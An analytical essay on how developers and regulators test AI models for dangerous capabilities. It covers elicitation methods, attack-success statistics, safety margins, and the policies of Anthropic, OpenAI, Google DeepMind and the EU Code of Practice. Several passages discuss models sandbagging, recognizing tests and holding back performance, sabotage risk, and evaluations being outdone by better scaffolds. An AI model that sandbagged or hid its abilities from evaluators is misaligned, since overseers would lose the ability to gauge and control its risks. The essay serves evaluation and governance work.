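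Testers can partly show that a dangerous ability is absent by using tasks that are easier than the real danger. A model that can't break into a practice network with a known flaw and no alarms is unlikely to get into a guarded one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also required the company to make a compelling case that it had not left out any substantial threat. But testers can't write an easier version of a danger they haven't imagined, so their conclusion should cover only the dangers they considered.

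The assumption that testers do at least as well as users has been badly wrong before. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Redwood Research thinks developers can defend this premise by comparing the testers' labor and skills with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the terrorists working alone who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors can't match everyone who publishes new scaffolds, but they can read the same publications as the terrorists. Testers may also have a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and permission to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart accept that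 this could work in principle but think current tests fall well short. The testers lose much of their advantage if someone steals the weights. The premise is therefore fairly believable when the attackers are amateurs and the weights are secure, but much less believable when the attacker is a government.

Checking that the model wasn't holding back (sandbagging) is harder. Redwood Research lists three reassuring signs: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones. The first is no longer very reassuring, because leading models can now recognize tests and lower their performance. The other two still help, because a model that sandbags on a few tasks will have odd gaps in its results, and ordinary training will probably stop a model from sandbagging on many. But people can notice an odd gap only if they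 know what score to expect, and nobody knows how good a model should be at fooling a probe that reads its internal activity.

Developers usually counter sandbagging by training the model on the dangerous tasks, but this can miss some cases. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks is to conspire with another AI system, a model that sandbags only on that task may never sandbag during training, so the training would not correct it. Training on human examples may also suit a model badly. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that copied the experts might do worse.

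Finally, other people keep improving scaffolds and training methods after the test. Redwood Research doubts that any team of testers could stand in for the whole machine learning research community. It suggests that developers test only what a model can do under present conditions and repeat the tests as conditions change. That works only if the developer can restrict or withdraw the model after a bad result, which it can do for a model on its own servers but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

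### An ability that succeeds 0.3% of the time

Suppose a model with a certain scaffold has a 0.3% chance of carrying out an attack on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.997^50, or 86%, so a test of that size would probably find no successful attack. But a popular model has more than enough users to make 1,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one of those succeeds is 1 − 0.997^1000, or 95%.

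Both figures apply to only one setup. If an attacker finds a scaffold that raises the success rate to 3%, 50 attempts will usually produce at least one success.

| Attempts | Chance of no success at 0.3% | Chance of no success at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 22% |
| 200 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | almost 0% |

By the calculation used for robot trials, 50 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%, and 1,000 rule out rates above 0.3%. Testers can't rule out a success across very large numbers of attempts just by repeating the test. To be 95% confident that a million attempts would have at most a 5% chance of even one success, they would need about 58 million failures in a row. They would also have to start again with every new scaffold.

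### Testing easier component skills

Testers can learn more from the same number of attempts by testing each step of the attack separately. Suppose the attack has five steps, the model is equally good at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. If the model completes the whole attack 0.3% of the time, it completes each step about 31% of the time. If testers start the model at any one step, 50 attempts at that step will produce about 16 successes, whereas 50 attempts at the whole attack will probably produce none.

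Tests of components can also support a claim that an ability is absent. If a model never completes a step that every version of an attack requires, it can't complete the attack. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025 to assess the danger that a model might automate AI research. It considered a model safely below that level of ability if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A test like this takes little effort and is fairly convincing when a model fails, but it can't rule out the larger ability if the model passes.

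Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the easier skills will always appear first. One improvement might produce the easier and the dangerous skills together. A model that lacks one skill might also learn it during the attack from material it reads. Even when the easier skills come first, the warning may be short. If the model in the example improves from 31% to 80% on each step, its success rate for the whole attack rises from 0.3% to 33%. A developer who waits for the first complete success may have very little time left, so it makes sense to act while the model still fails at some steps.

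### Margins, forecasts and expert help

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the ability a model has shown and the level the developer considers dangerous. Early company policies expressed this gap in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), earlier testing rules specified a sixfold buffer and 1% of compute for elicitation.

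It is hard to know whether a sixfold margin is enough. Some of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance far more than a sixfold increase in training compute would, so a single new one could have exceeded the margin for some tasks. The gains may be smaller with newer models, but a developer would have to measure them to know.

Developers can also test a series of smaller models and extrapolate the trend to a larger one. If the success rate rose from 0.003% to 0.03% and then to 0.3% with each tenfold increase in training compute, the next model might reach 3%. But a rate of 0.003% means one success in about 33,000 attempts, so testers would usually need partial credit or component tests to detect the start of the trend. The trend also may not continue. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a new elicitation method could raise many abilities at once, and that tests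 of current models can't predict a breakthrough in how developers build models.

Testers can also have an expert help the model past the points where it gets stuck. If the model and the expert still fail, that is much better evidence that the ability is absent than the model failing alone. If they succeed, the testers learn which steps the model needed help with, such as connecting to the robot in Project Fetch. The testers also need to know what the expert can do without the model, or they may credit the model with the expert's work.

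Developers also have to decide when to repeat these assessments. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full new assessment if a model's results on relevant tests improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would produce. It also ran one after six months of improvements in elicitation and fine-tuning, using calendar time because it had no good way to measure those improvements. Six months is a reasonable limit for routine checks, but a change as large as the one from Project Naptime justifies retesting at once.

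### Have margins and forecasts held?

Anthropic could not tell whether it had the sixfold buffer. In an October 2024 review, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also left out basic ways to draw out the model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The company thought this posed minimal risk, since abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve the results.

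In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. That was sensible, because the report could still be useful if the judgment about the model's ability was wrong.

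On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. Less than a month later, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and exploit them without human help.

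The tests gave OpenAI a warning before it released Astra. The margin worked less well, because OpenAI's rules require safeguards while a Critical model is in development, and the company was still tightening its controls when it made the announcement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the tighter controls. OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the announcement doesn't establish that it had.

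These cases show that a developer can quickly go from being confident that an ability is absent to being unsure. Because they are few and come from companies' accounts of their own work, they can't establish how often margins hold.

### What do the EU and the companies require?

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Companies may ignore the Code if they can show they comply by other means.

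The Code requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Companies can do this by adjusting computing time, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

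The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires companies to make forecasts. They divide each major risk into levels and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties, and may use ranges of dates or probabilities. They must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments they run lighter tests at points they choose, and these tests don't have to meet the elicitation standard.

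"State of the art" is a demanding standard, but it is relative to known methods. The testers who got 5% from GPT-4 Turbo might have met it until someone published the better scaffold. A company can therefore follow the Code carefully and still miss an ability that nobody yet knows how to elicit.

The companies' own policies differ mainly in how much they specify.

| Rules | How hard testers have to try | When they test again |
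|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least state-of-the-art methods, matched to likely misusers | At points the company chooses throughout the model's life |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highest settings, almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds | For new frontier models, and as needed when elicitation improves |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Suitable scaffolds, computing time and other aids | When a new version is much more capable, and more often if progress speeds up |
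| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant effort, but no fixed method | In a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about elicitation. It also requires fine-tuning when the company plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. If a model is sandbagging, testers must overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit on its abilities. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

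Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers set an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, so that a model should set off the alert before it reaches that level. If a model passes the threshold but still seems far from danger, the company may move the threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a company explain away a warning. Google DeepMind says its tests need to be conservative because others may try much harder to elicit dangerous abilities than it does to assess them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try harder and can use its own progress as evidence.

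Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from fixed numbers for deciding when to retest a model. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Outsiders could have checked those numbers fairly easily, so the newer rules are harder to enforce, though they are easier to defend because nobody had good evidence that the old numbers were right.

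Anthropic has also changed its rule for unclear evidence. Its 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a dangerous level unless it could show that the model was well below that level. The July 2026 policy no longer includes that rule. It recommends that all developers make strong arguments for safety, but commits Anthropic to doing so only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The older rule was better suited to the limits of testing, because it required the company to take precautions when tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's reason for the broader change is that a careful company might stop while less careful ones continue. That is a real problem, but it is unrelated to whether the tests are reliable.

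### Can tests do more than set a lower bound?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They say testers have no principled way to tell whether a model has performed as well as it can, and more training or a new scaffold might turn any failure into a success. They therefore deny that a failed test alone is strong evidence that an ability is absent.

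When testers fail to find an ability, how strongly this suggests that the ability is absent depends on how likely they were to find it if the model had it. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model can carry out an attack. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9% if their methods would reveal such an ability 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if their methods would reveal it 20% of the time.

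Researchers can estimate these detection rates with password-locked models, though real sandbagging may work differently. Redwood Research adds that no one can build such a test for an ability so hard to elicit that it has never been seen. A 90% detection rate on locked models might therefore greatly overstate the rate for an unfamiliar ability.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test establishes a permanent limit on what a model can do under every method, but most decisions don't require one. A company choosing safeguards for the next six months can use a claim that specifies the danger, the attackers' skill and budget, the methods, the number of attempts and the date. For example, OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss-120b supports the claim that a skilled team with plenty of computing power could not use 2025 methods to train the model to a High level in biology or cybersecurity.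 Another team can challenge that claim by trying a different approach, which would be much harder with a bare statement that the model is safe.

Claims that a model lacks an ability are strongest when the concern is misuse by people, since testers can try to outdo the people they worry about. Barnett and Thiergart think such claims are much weaker for a model that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human knows how to bring out. They also note that testing after training may come too late if developers have already given the model important work inside the company. To guard against that danger, developers need to limit what a model can access as well as test what it can do.

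### Are there similar rules for robots?

None of the three companies' policies has a danger level for controlling robots in general. Anthropic lists robotics among the fields in which automated research could be dangerous, but for now it tests only for automated AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for biology comes closest. A model can reach it by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the necessary equipment. A realistic test of that might well involve laboratory robots.

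The EU's Code could apply to some robots indirectly. Companies have to consider other software into which someone might foreseeably integrate their model, which could include a robot's control software. But the Code covers only very severe risks from the most advanced models, so it wouldn't require anyone to find out whether someone could make a household robot hurt its owner.

Ordinary machine safety law covers some of this. The EU's Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to consider a machine's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. But this is less demanding than having a skilled team attempt the misuse with the best available model.

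Unlike software, a robot has a body that sets upper limits testers can measure. An arm that can lift only two kilograms won't pick up a ten-kilogram pot, whichever model controls it. A manufacturer can rule out some dangers by limiting a robot's strength and speed, without testing any model. But a weak arm can still turn on a stove or mix the wrong cleaning products. Whether it will do so depends on the model, so a rule like the EU's would have to require a new test when the model changes, even if the body stays the same.
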